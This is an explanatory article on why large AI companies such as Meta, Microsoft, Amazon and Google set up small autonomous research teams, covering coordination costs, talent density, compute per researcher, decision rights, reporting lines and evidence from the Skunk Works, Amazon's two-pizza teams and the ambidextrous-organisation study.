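# Small autonomous research teams inside large AI companies: reasons, set-up and trade-offs

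## What is a lab-style structure?

In a lab-style structure, a company divides its research among small units, each of which has its own leader and aim and chooses its own methods. In AI, such a unit often has about ten members and answers to few managers. One example is Meta's TBD Lab, which builds the company's main models.

The labs in a lab-style structure are research units inside a larger company, which supplies their money and computing power. "Lab" also has other meanings in AI. People call OpenAI and Anthropic "frontier labs", meaning whole companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of their time. The word is also applied to start-ups. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, counts among the "neolabs" a company named Noeri, which two Stanford professors launched with $110 million. A lab can also be an incubator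 that turns ideas into trial products, such as Google Labs.

### The work behind a frontier model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of building six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

In pre-training, the first stage, the largest model was trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage takes most of the computing power, so the team made its main choices beforehand using small experiments. Mid-training continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Over the two stages, the team raised the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

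In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks in a practice environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and training strengthened the behaviour that led to success. Merging the five into one model took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model showed some remaining gaps, so the team did a last round of training on worked examples to address them. The team evaluated the model throughout, partly to catch changes that improved one ability but damaged another.

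Labs also do work outside these stages. Exploratory researchers try new training objectives or network designs that may never reach a product. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together, and product staff decide what customers will get.

Head counts for this work are hard to find because the leading companies closely guard the structure of their training teams, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Developers of open models, however, often list their contributors by stage. The table below compares K2-Horizon with a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, which published its list in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and with a smaller Japanese project that Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. The K2-Horizon figures cover core contributors only.

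| Stage | Nemotron 3 | K2-Horizon | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 68 | 11 | 6 |
| Pre-training | 21 | 13, with infrastructure | 4 |
| Post-training | 73 | 30 on data, 17 on methods and infrastructure | 3 on data, 1 on methods |
| Evaluation | 29, with safety and release | 20 | 6 |
| General infrastructure | 24 | no separate entry | 3 |
| Running the finished model | 32 | 12 | no entry |
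| Product | 8 | no entry | no entry |

Many people appear in several rows, and a week's help counts as much as a year's, so the figures give only a rough idea of where the effort goes. The LLM-jp-4 list has 17 names, and one person, Takashi Kodama, appears in ten of its eleven categories. Two other projects fall between the extremes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) credits 36 people with a model that had not yet gone through post-training, nearly half of them for data and model development. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a much smaller model, lists ten core contributors, six of whom worked on post-training, along with 20 other contributors and five leads and managers.

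Interconnects argues that the numbers are uneven because a company can easily add people to gather data, write tests and integrate the pieces, but cannot easily add to the few who make the final choices about a model's architecture and data. It says the core modelling teams at successful companies stay small while everything around them grows. The article rests partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs, which outsiders cannot check. NVIDIA's list fits the claim well, with three times as many people on pre-training data as on pre-training itself, but the K2-Horizon list does not, at least for pre-training.

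The number of people needed also depends on how new the work is. Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, had more than 20 authors and ran from mid-July to late November 2024. According to Interconnects, two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach now that the recipe is public. So ten people are plenty for repeating a known method and may be enough for one stage, or for the core of a small model, but they are far too few for everything in the Nemotron column.

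### Two other ways to organise the work

A company can instead group its researchers by function. One department gathers data, another trains models, a third tests them, and each reports up its own line. Crawford explains in *Amazon's "two-pizza teams"* that in ordinary businesses this makes the chief executive and a few senior colleagues the main point of coordination for every product, and usually nobody below them is responsible for a single product's profit or loss. In AI research, someone with a new training method must ask one department for data and another for tests, and only a manager above both can resolve conflicting priorities.

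A flagship model programme is a large, centrally run effort to build the company's main model, such as Google's Gemini. It may well contain functional departments, so the two forms overlap, but in a programme everyone works to one schedule towards the same release. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on what it took to train one such model. No single cluster of computers offered enough compute, so OpenAI had to train across several, and "many different work streams" had to come together in a short time.

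In a lab-style structure, each unit takes its own idea through as many stages as it can, and two units may pursue opposite answers to the same question. Their results don't have to fit into one product until someone decides that an idea belongs in it. The drawback is that units may duplicate each other's work. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, an account of a research unit he helped found at Microsoft, John Langford (2026) mentions at least four separate efforts to develop a pipeline for building models. The rest of Microsoft Research could not see the code for three of them.

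In practice, companies mix these forms, and post-training has become easier to divide among teams. Developers increasingly train specialist models in parallel and combine them afterwards, as the K2 Team did with its five versions. According to an Interconnects overview of post-training recipes, this approach caught on partly because the work is easy to spread across an organisation. A flagship programme can therefore contain many teams of ten that might look just like labs on an organisation chart, though each has a narrow assignment and a deadline that someone else set.

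### Skunk Works, two-pizza teams and early DeepMind

The idea predates language models. In 1943 the American aircraft maker Lockheed began work on a jet fighter, the XP-80, under the engineer Kelly Johnson, whose group became the Skunk Works. Johnson's working rules date from that project, and Lockheed formalised them in the early 1950s. Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")* reproduces them from the company's page. Under the first rule, the manager has "practically complete control of his program in all aspects" and reports to a division president or higher. Another restricts the number of people with any connection to the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the normal figure. The rules also required the military, as the customer, to keep its own project office small.

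Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* describes the rules as still in use. The history *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* reports that the group built many of its new aircraft on budget and in 180 days, and attributes this partly to the trust that Lockheed's management and the project's funders in Washington placed in Johnson. His superiors granted him his freedom, and his record justified it.

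Amazon's version is the "two-pizza" team, one small enough for two pizzas to feed. That typically means five to ten people, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The team is responsible for its product from first idea through testing to daily operation, so AWS advises companies to keep each component small enough for one team to own completely. That advice is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the people who choose the data, run the training and design the tests all work on the same model.

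SHRM's *Inside Day 1* explains that Amazon puts one or more of these teams under a "single-threaded owner", a leader who pursues one initiative and protects the teams from distractions. Crawford considers a team's size less important than what Amazon calls its fitness function, a single business measure agreed between the team's leader and the company's senior executives. The team is free to work out how to improve that measure but does not choose it alone. GeekWire reports that much of Amazon later outgrew the format, although the AWS division for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) has returned to it, with dozens of small teams.

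Small teams had a different origin at DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent. In an early 2023 interview, quoted at length in 94040's newsletter essay *Google*, a former researcher recalled that DeepMind recruited mainly from universities and that its researchers were building careers on publications. Promotions depended on credit, which went to a paper's first and last authors. Only about two people could therefore benefit from a project, and speculative projects of two or three people became usual. Fifty people on one project was "unheard of" until shortly before he left, and he thought that only large language models had changed this.

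By his account, OpenAI began by copying DeepMind and hired star researchers, all of whom left within about a year. It then recruited strong engineers who had often published nothing, dropped the title of research scientist and put large groups to work on one system. This is one person's recollection, but if it is right, DeepMind's small teams came as much from the rules of academic credit as from any theory of how research should run. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI group, into what its chief executive called "one focused team" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

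### What a team may decide for itself

A team's size is a poor guide to its freedom. All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) describes how growth weakened Amazon's small-team model. As services multiplied and came to depend on one another, a team that had once owned a problem from end to end needed agreement from several others before it wrote any code, even if its size had not changed.

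Large groups can also be loosely managed. Google Brain was an entire research division, but Jeff Dean, who oversaw it, "let people do their thing", according to a former senior engineer whom 94040 quotes from a *WIRED* article. The same engineer said DeepMind "felt like an army", which seems at odds with the description of people there pursuing speculative ideas in twos and threes. Perhaps both accounts are accurate, and DeepMind's small projects chose their own methods while its chief, Demis Hassabis, set the direction.

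It is more useful to ask which decisions a team controls. An autonomous team is a unit that can make a stated set of decisions without approval from above. The authority to settle any one of them is a decision right, and a company can grant some and keep others:

- the topic, or which problem to work on;
- the methods, including when to abandon an approach;
- hiring, which covers whom to take on and what to pay them;
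- compute, meaning how many chips the team gets and for how long (Tülu 3 kept between 100 and 600 busy for its whole run);
- publication of papers, code and data;
- release, or whether people outside the company may use the model.

These rights depend on one another. A team that is free to choose its topics can do little with that freedom if it cannot get chips, and even with chips it may have to wait for another department to provide data. AWS's *Breaking Through Bureaucracy*, a guide to setting up a first autonomous team, recommends a leader with "full decision rights" and treats every dependency on another team as a defect. A company may still keep the right to decide on releases, even if it gives the team all the others, because a mistake in a release reaches the public.

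Langford's unit, AI Frontiers, was a mixed case. It had about 50 people inside Microsoft Research, who chose their topics by a process he places somewhere between "top down" and "bottom up". They shared their code with colleagues by default. Compute was often a severe bottleneck. The unit also had no say in its own future, a right that such lists seldom include. In September 2026 Microsoft moved it into a much larger division, Microsoft AI, without its consent. Langford could not get his research used there, or even seriously considered, and he left.

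## Why would a large company want research teams of about ten people?

Executives who favour small research teams say they spend less time on coordination, make better use of exceptional people and give each researcher more computing power. These executives also hope to attract researchers who might otherwise start companies, and to try several ideas at once. Critics suspect that some companies use these arguments to excuse job cuts or to work around a failed department.

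### Fewer people to coordinate

Brooks (1975) made the argument about coordination in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drawing on his experience of managing OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. He pointed out that adding workers speeds a job up in proportion only if they don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton, and programmers do need to. The work of training newcomers grows in proportion to their number, but the work of communication grows faster. If each person must coordinate separately with every other, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain.

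A team of ten has 45 links between pairs of members. Each member has nine colleagues, which gives 90, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A group of 100 has 4,950 links, or 110 times as many. If the company splits those 100 people into ten teams of ten, each team has 45 internal links, for a total of 450. If each team also appoints one liaison to talk to the other nine liaisons, that adds 45 links, bringing the total to 495.

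| Arrangement | People | Links |
|---|---|---|
| One team of ten | 10 | 45 |
| One team of 50 | 50 | 1,225 |
| One group of 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Ten teams of ten, one liaison each | 100 | 495 |
| Ten teams of ten, all agreeing on one shared model | 100 | 4,950 |

Dividing people into teams reduces communication only because 4,455 pairs of people no longer have to talk, which is fine if the teams work on separate things. But suppose all ten teams contribute to one model. A change in the training data can affect results for the people doing reinforcement learning and the people writing tests, so almost anyone's decision can matter to anyone else. If every pair has to settle such questions directly, the number of pairs who must talk returns to 4,950. Even if only a tenth of the separated pairs need to talk, the total nearly doubles, to about 940.

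Teams working on a shared model could also communicate only through liaisons, but each team would then have to accept whatever its liaison agreed with the other nine. This would keep the number of links low but take away much of the teams' freedom. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument for small teams with separate aims, but a weak one for dividing a flagship programme into autonomous labs.

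For large projects, Brooks recommended something closer to a hierarchy. He adopted Harlan Mills's proposal for a ten-person "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the software. A second knows all the code and discusses ideas with the first, and the other eight support them, for example by testing the program or building tools. With 200 people in 20 such teams, only the 20 lead programmers have to coordinate, which takes 190 links instead of 19,900. Brooks added that the project would still need a system architect to design the whole system from the top down.

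In October 2025 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the coordination argument in a memo announcing about 600 job cuts in the company's AI division. He wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would be more "load-bearing". Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* and Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quote the memo.

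The division had several thousand people. If it had 3,000, the cuts would have removed a fifth of the staff and 36% of the possible links between them. But most of those people probably never needed to talk to each other, and an unused link takes up no one's time. The delay in a decision depends mainly on how many people have to agree to it. Even large layoffs don't necessarily reduce that number, whereas a company can reduce it without dismissing anyone by giving teams more decision rights.

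### Talent density

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that he had become "a little bit more convinced" that small, talent-dense teams were "the optimal configuration for driving frontier research" (transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). A talent-dense team is one with a high share of exceptionally able members.

He contrasted this work with Instagram, Facebook and Meta's advertising system, where many hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work at once. Those systems have well-developed testing tools, so an engineer can try a change without understanding everything else. For research on superintelligence, which Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

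Zuckerberg's argument makes some sense for frontier models. Changes to a model interact, which is why the K2-Horizon team kept checking whether improving one ability had damaged another. A person who understands the whole model may foresee such a conflict. Probably no one can keep every detail of the data, software and hardware in their head, though, so Zuckerberg presumably meant the main design choices.

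He also thinks few people are capable of this. In a September 2025 podcast interview excerpted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he called each seat on the team "incredibly precious". He wanted few layers of management because people's technical skills start to decay soon after they become managers. On another podcast, he compared the team to a boat and said that one person who isn't pulling their weight does far more harm on this team than in other parts of the company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*).

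Zuckerberg, however, used "small" to describe teams much larger than ten. "You need 50 to 100 people", he said, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*, and TBD Lab reportedly had about 50 at the time. A team of 50 has 27 times as many links between members as a team of ten. He was arguing against departments of many hundreds, which is not a reason to prefer ten people to 50.

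Brooks cites an old study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, who found that the best programmers in an experienced group were about ten times as productive as the worst. They also found no correlation between experience and performance. Brooks doubted that this second finding was true everywhere, but if it holds for AI researchers, a company that pays for long experience could easily pick the wrong people.

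Brooks thought a small, sharp team should have no more than ten members, but that such a team was "too slow for really big systems". OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined ten people building it, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, with another factor of seven because a small team communicates more easily. They would still need about ten years (5,000/(10 × 7 × 7)), and by then the product might be obsolete.

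Companies get round this problem by giving a small team a lot of support. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to make reinforcement-learning tasks full-time, about 60 times the number of people reported to be in TBD Lab in September 2025. The small, highly skilled team makes the main choices but depends on a large organisation for its training material.

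Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said in April 2026 that ten people had built the company's audio model and that its image team had fewer than ten. "We need fewer people who are more empowered", he told VentureBeat (*Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI*). The transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1, had an average word error rate of 3.8% across 25 languages on a standard test. In Microsoft's own comparison, it beat OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 in all 25.

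Suleyman attributed most of the gains to the model's architecture and data. His staff also write much of their code with AI tools, which may partly explain why so few people were enough. But *Microsoft Bets on Proprietary AI to Reduce Costs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that a wider group supported the ten by finding data and dealing with suppliers. VentureBeat notes that these are specialised models and that a frontier language model is far harder to build. The case is good evidence that ten people can make an excellent transcription model if others help with the data, but not that they could make a model like Gemini.

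Talented people may also work badly together. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that adding high performers beyond a certain point led to worse results, though the effect was small and the industry was different. Suleyman has similarly accused Meta of "hiring a lot of individuals, rather than maybe creating a team".

### More compute for each researcher

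When the number of chips is fixed, each researcher gets more of them if there are fewer researchers. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for research, and a useful experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week. The company could run ten experiments at a time, so each person on a ten-person team could start a new one every week, while each of 500 researchers would get a turn once every 50 weeks.

With the same chips, a company can run as many experiments with ten researchers as with 500. In the smaller team, each researcher can follow up a result at once, and fewer ideas compete for the chips. This is an advantage if the other 490 people would mostly add ideas that the company doesn't have the chips to test, but not if their ideas are better and the company is good at choosing among them.

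A company could also keep all 500 researchers and give most of the chips to ten of them. The ten would have almost as much compute as in a separate unit, but the others would probably resent it. A separate unit makes an unequal division easier to defend. The number of chips per researcher matters more for experiments than for the final training of a large model, which may occupy most of a company's research chips however many people work on it.

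Zuckerberg often makes this argument. On the July 2025 call he said Meta needed a leading stock of computing hardware so that its researchers would have "more compute per person". By September he was claiming that Meta was "way higher on compute per researcher than any other lab". Outsiders cannot check this because they don't know how many researchers each company has or how many chips it gives them. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, but that a meaningful part of it will go to recommendation systems and advertising.

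He has also used compute per researcher as a selling point in recruiting. In a July 2025 interview, he said it gave Meta an edge both in research and in "attracting the best people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He thought the press had paid too little attention to it as a reason for joining Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. The other attraction he named was "having a clean slate".

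In the same interview with The Information, Zuckerberg argued that if a company is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, it makes sense to do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers, because their pay is "still quite small compared to the overall investment". Press reports at the time put individual offers at $100 million to $200 million, though he said those figures were not accurate by themselves. Seventy people at $100 million each would cost $7 billion, or about a tenth of the $66–72 billion that Meta then expected to spend on capital projects in 2025. At $200 million each, they would cost about a fifth. Either amount could be worth paying if better researchers kept the company from wasting even a modest share of its chips.

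However, a small team does not automatically get a lot of compute, as the shortages in Langford's unit at Microsoft showed. That depends on the company's decision to give the team chips, which the company can reverse without changing the team's size.

### Researchers who could start their own companies

Well-known AI researchers can leave and raise money for a start-up, as the founders of the neolabs have done. A large company that wants to keep them has to offer something comparable. In a small unit, they can direct their own research, choose their colleagues and have few managers, without having to raise money or buy chips.

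Meta has hired some founders. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, joined the company in 2025, and Axios mentions him as a recent recruit in its report on hiring for TBD Lab. Kan and colleagues name three more members of the start-up's founding team who moved to Meta's AI division. It is hard to know how much the offer of small teams influenced these moves, since Meta was also offering enormous pay and plenty of chips.

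The structure has not stopped people from leaving. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Ethan Knight resigned from Meta's core team after less than a month and returned to OpenAI. Rishabh Agarwal, who left Meta's AI staff without joining that team, wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". A company can match a start-up's freedom and computing power more easily than the experience of building something of one's own.

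Google has had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 after 27 years (Hsiao, 2026, *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure*). The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *谷歌AI大地震* ("Google's AI earthquake") that Google lost four core AI scientists within 24 hours, and that everyone who wrote the Transformer paper has now left the company. That paper introduced the network design used in most current language models.

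These departures show how hard it is to keep famous researchers, but they aren't evidence that small autonomous teams would have kept them. Dean presumably had as much freedom as anyone at Google. A company can also take back the freedom it grants, as Langford's group found when Microsoft moved it into another division. A researcher considering a start-up therefore has good reason to ask how long the promised autonomy will last.

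Special treatment for a few can also drive others away. The Philadelphia Inquirer warned in July 2025 that public contests for expensive recruits could make existing staff feel undervalued. An outside commentator it quoted thought Meta might have "attrition problems" as a result, and said it was "not great to just have a trophy case of researchers" because even a very talented team needs cohesion.

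### Several bets at once

Nobody knows which research ideas will work, so a company may do better to back several. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of success and needs ten people. With 100 people, the company can try ten ideas, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it puts all 100 people on one idea, that idea would need a 65% chance of success to be as good a choice. The company also loses less work when a small team abandons an idea. A team of ten that gives up after six months has used five person-years, compared with 50 for a team of 100.

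This calculation holds only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. If all ten teams start from the same pre-trained model and that model has a serious weakness, they may all fail. The company must also be willing to stop a team whose leader still believes in the idea, which is awkward if it has promised that leader autonomy.

A project is easier to stop if people have agreed beforehand on what would count as failure. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that at Microsoft AI "we work in small teams with falsifiable goals over short time periods". A falsifiable goal is one that a test can show the team has missed, such as reducing a model's errors by a stated amount within six weeks. By a "hill-climbing machine" Suleyman meant an organisation that keeps improving its models, cycle after cycle, and all the models he announced share the same infrastructure. He did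 not present small teams as a way to back rival ideas, and they may have more in common with the parts of a flagship programme than with independent labs.

Zuckerberg takes nearly the opposite view of time limits and sets no deadlines for TBD Lab, because nobody can tell how long research will take and its members already put themselves under great pressure. He told Sources that a deadline would only make them "suboptimize the problem" when he wants them to "go for the full thing". Having no deadlines may suit a team with one very ambitious aim, but it leaves the company without an agreed time to check whether the idea is working.

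A team can also be too small to give an idea a fair test. Before he helped to found his unit in 2023, Langford had concluded that a researcher working alone could no longer move fast enough or assemble strong baselines, the existing methods against which researchers compare a new one. A good idea was likely to arrive late and look unconvincing. If a company judges ideas on such weak tests, it will stop some that deserved to continue. Langford favoured an organised group of about 50, which he thought did much better for its size, but it is unclear from his account whether ten would have been enough.

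Backing many ideas also conflicts with giving each researcher more compute. If the company with 10,000 chips has a single team of ten, each person gets 1,000 chips. If it has ten such teams, each person gets 100, the same as in an undivided department of 100 people. A company needs far more chips to back many ideas and still give each researcher an unusual amount of compute.

Some executives would rather not spread their money across many projects. Langford, who disagreed with the leaders of Microsoft AI about the value of research, accepts that there is plenty of evidence that bigger models predict better and that, for a business, the returns from building them are far more predictable than the returns from research. A company confident of those returns has less reason to pay for ten experiments of which nine will probably fail.

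### A way round a failing department

A more sceptical reading is that companies set up small units because their large ones have gone wrong. Zuckerberg more or less said this about Meta when he told Sources that he didn't feel the company was on the trajectory it needed to be at the frontier, so he "decided that we should take a step back and build a new lab". Axios reported that Meta had concluded its older AI groups were too bureaucratic.

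Starting a new team can be a sensible response to that problem, because it has no old projects to defend and no long chain of approvals. But these benefits come as much from being new as from being small, and they may fade as the team grows and other departments come to depend on its work. Starting a new team also doesn't by itself fix the old department, which may get worse if its best people leave to join the new team.

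The other suspicion is that executives praise small teams when they want to cut jobs. When Wang's memo became public, SiliconANGLE (2025) called his claim that smaller teams get more done "the usual excuse". Meta answered that it still valued the people affected. Wang described them as "a talented group of individuals" whose skills other parts of the company needed. Meta encouraged them to apply for other jobs there and expected most to find one.

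Meta probably did not make the cuts mainly to save money. The cuts spared TBD Lab, which went on hiring. Three months earlier, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, had told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, largely because of the technical staff the company was recruiting. Meta seems to have been replacing one group of AI staff with a smaller and much more expensive one. That fits both Zuckerberg's belief in talent density and the sceptics' view that he had lost confidence in his existing staff.

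## How is a small research team set up alongside the larger organisation?

Large companies have mostly set up one special AI research unit at a time, often with more than ten people, and have attached each to the rest of the organisation differently. None appears to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it was dividing its AI research into units of about ten. For each unit, the company has to decide its aim, how long it will run, whom its leader reports to, where its staff come from, what they earn, how it gets chips, and how its results reach a product or the company's main model.

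Meta has the closest thing to a general plan for small units, but it covers software tools, not AI research. Citing Business Insider's account of an internal memo, The Decoder describes a pilot in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. About 1,000 people who build developer tools are to work in "AI-native pods", small teams that mix professions, so an engineer might also do design work. Meta said team sizes would stay the same, so the change may be more about job titles and duties than about making teams smaller.

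Meta reorganised its AI researchers into much bigger groups. In May 2025 its product chief, Chris Cox, split one large AI organisation into smaller ones and kept FAIR, the long-standing research unit, separate, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Three months later Meta divided its new AI division of several thousand people into four groups. Even TBD Lab, the most selective of them, had "a few dozen" members, according to the company's finance chief, quoted in Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025).

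### Four labs compared

Google Labs, the company's product incubator, began in 2002 as a public website for experiments, closed in 2011 and later returned under the same name. Its head, Josh Woodward, is responsible for NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents users supply, and Project Genie, which generates virtual worlds. nextbigwhat's *Google Labs VP* (2026) calls Google Labs the company's largest and longest-running labs team. In April 2025 Google also put Woodward in charge of the Gemini app, so Labs shares its head with one of the company's main AI products.

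Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it was expanding a similar incubator, Anthropic Labs. Mike Krieger left his role as chief product officer to build experimental products there with Ben Mann, a company co-founder.

OpenAI started OAI Labs in September 2025 to invent new ways for people to work with AI. Its leader, Joanne Jang, had run the group that shaped ChatGPT's personality. TechCrunch said she would report to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, for the time being. Her old group of roughly 14 people joined the much larger post-training department rather than OAI Labs.

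Amazon's AGI SF Lab was the only one of the four whose main purpose was research on models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things a person can.) Amazon founded the lab in San Francisco in December 2024 under David Luan, with several dozen people from Adept, a start-up he had led. In its launch statement, Amazon invited "a few dozen" more people to apply. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that the lab grew to about 80 people at its peak.

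| Unit | Size | Leader | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Labs | not stated | Josh Woodward | running in October 2026 |
| Anthropic Labs | not stated | Mike Krieger and Ben Mann | expanding in January 2026 |
| OAI Labs | not stated | Joanne Jang | founded in September 2025 |
| Amazon AGI SF Lab | about 80 at its peak | David Luan, then Bryan Silverthorn | site closed in July 2026 |

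Some units have had ten or fewer members, including the Microsoft teams that built the company's audio and image models and OpenAI's seven-person mission alignment team. But these were individual teams with particular jobs, and neither company split up a whole research department to create them.

### An aim and an end date

Amazon gave its San Francisco lab the broad aim of developing "new foundational capabilities" for AI agents that act in the digital and physical worlds. Its research goals included agents that learn from human feedback, correct their own mistakes and infer what a user wants. Amazon promised each team a "long-term commitment to pursue high-risk, high-payoff research" and set no end date.

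The lab lasted about 19 months. In The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*, a company spokesperson explains the cuts as "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". That describes a change in Amazon's priorities and leaves open whether the research bets had failed. The lab's aim was so broad that either Luan or his superiors would have struggled to show whether it had succeeded.

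A team with a narrower aim can finish its work. In 2026 Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026) also mentions tensions inside Google over AlphaFold's commercial returns, so finishing the work may not have been the only reason for the breakup.

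A team whose aim can never be completed lasts only as long as executives want it to. OpenAI created its mission alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Early in 2026 it disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*).

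A company can set a date for deciding whether to continue a team's research, and promise it people and chips until then, even though, as Zuckerberg says, nobody can set a deadline for a discovery. This limits what the company can lose, and a team with 12 months before its review knows that nobody will break it up in month five because a product is late. Without a review date, the decision tends to come up when money is short or a new executive arrives, which are poor times to judge research. The company and the team can also agree on a falsifiable goal of the kind Suleyman favours, such as showing that a new training method beats the old one at two model sizes.

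### Whom the leader reports to

The team leader's boss settles disputes with the rest of the company over people, chips and access to the main model, so a promise of autonomy depends on that person staying in the post. At Amazon, for example, Rohit Prasad, who oversaw the company's AGI work, left at the end of 2025. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, asked Peter DeSantis to lead a new organisation that combined the AGI team with chip design and quantum computing. In a message to staff that Amazon published, Jassy wrote that the company often starts new businesses wherever a customer first needs them and later reassesses where they belong.

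Luan resigned in February 2026, writing that the team would be "in great hands" with DeSantis (CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*). Bryan Silverthorn then led the lab, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*, until Amazon closed the site five months later. It isn't clear that the new reporting line caused the closure. Still, an executive who takes over a lab did not make the promises that led its staff to join, and has other projects that could use the money.

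Many small units report to someone very senior, which keeps the chain of approval short, but a company can only do this for a few of them. *Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Mann and Huang, 2026) charts more than 60 leaders and researchers in Meta's AI division, nearly 30 of whom reported directly to Alexandr Wang. Meeting 30 people for half an hour each takes 15 hours a week. If a company divided 1,000 researchers into teams of ten, it would have 100 leaders, and the same meetings would take 50 hours a week. The company would have to either put about ten managers between the leaders and the top, which brings back a layer that small teams are supposed to do without, or leave the leaders largely unsupervised.

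Meta has already partly reversed course. It spent a year telling managers to write code, but by September 2026 it was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

The best-known evidence on how to attach a new unit to a larger organisation comes from outside AI. *The Ambidextrous Organization*, a 2004 Harvard Business Review article by business-school professors Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, examines 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. It groups the attempts by organisational structure and compares how many in each group reached their goals.

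| Structure | How the company attached the project | Attempts | Reached their goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional design | Inside the existing departments and management | 7 | about a quarter |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the organisation, but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | none |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | none |
| Ambidextrous organisation | A separate unit, joined to the rest only through senior management | 15 | more than 90% |

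In an ambidextrous organisation, the new unit has its own processes and culture, and its staff don't need the established business to agree to their daily work. Senior executives oversee both, so they can move money or expertise between them and stop the established business from depriving the new unit of resources.

In the mid-1990s, *USA Today*'s publisher, Tom Curley, set up an online news service that was almost entirely independent of the newspaper. The newspaper's executives saw the service as a competitor and had little reason to help it, and the service struggled for resources. Curley later appointed a new head of the service from inside the company and had that person meet regularly with the leaders of the newspaper and the television operation. The staffs remained separate, but their leaders shared stories and planned together.

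The difference in success rates is too large to be explained by chance. More than 90% of 15 means at least 14 successes, and a quarter of seven presumably means two, so the comparison is roughly 14 out of 15 against two out of 20. The individual rows are much less certain. If unsupported teams had a 30% chance of success, all four teams in a sample of four would still fail about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

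The researchers themselves judged which structure each attempt had used and whether it had succeeded, which is a bigger concern than chance. Someone who already knows that a project failed may be quicker to conclude that senior managers didn't support it. Executives may also have given the most attention to projects that already looked promising, in which case the structure resulted from the project's promise rather than causing its success. And since the 35 attempts came from only 15 business units, some of them shared the same managers and markets.

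The study also included companies that changed structure partway through. Comparing the same project before and after the change deals with some of these problems. Seven of the eight projects that switched to the ambidextrous form then did substantially better, and two of the three that switched away from it did substantially worse. But companies usually reorganise a project when it is going badly, and some of these projects would have recovered anyway.

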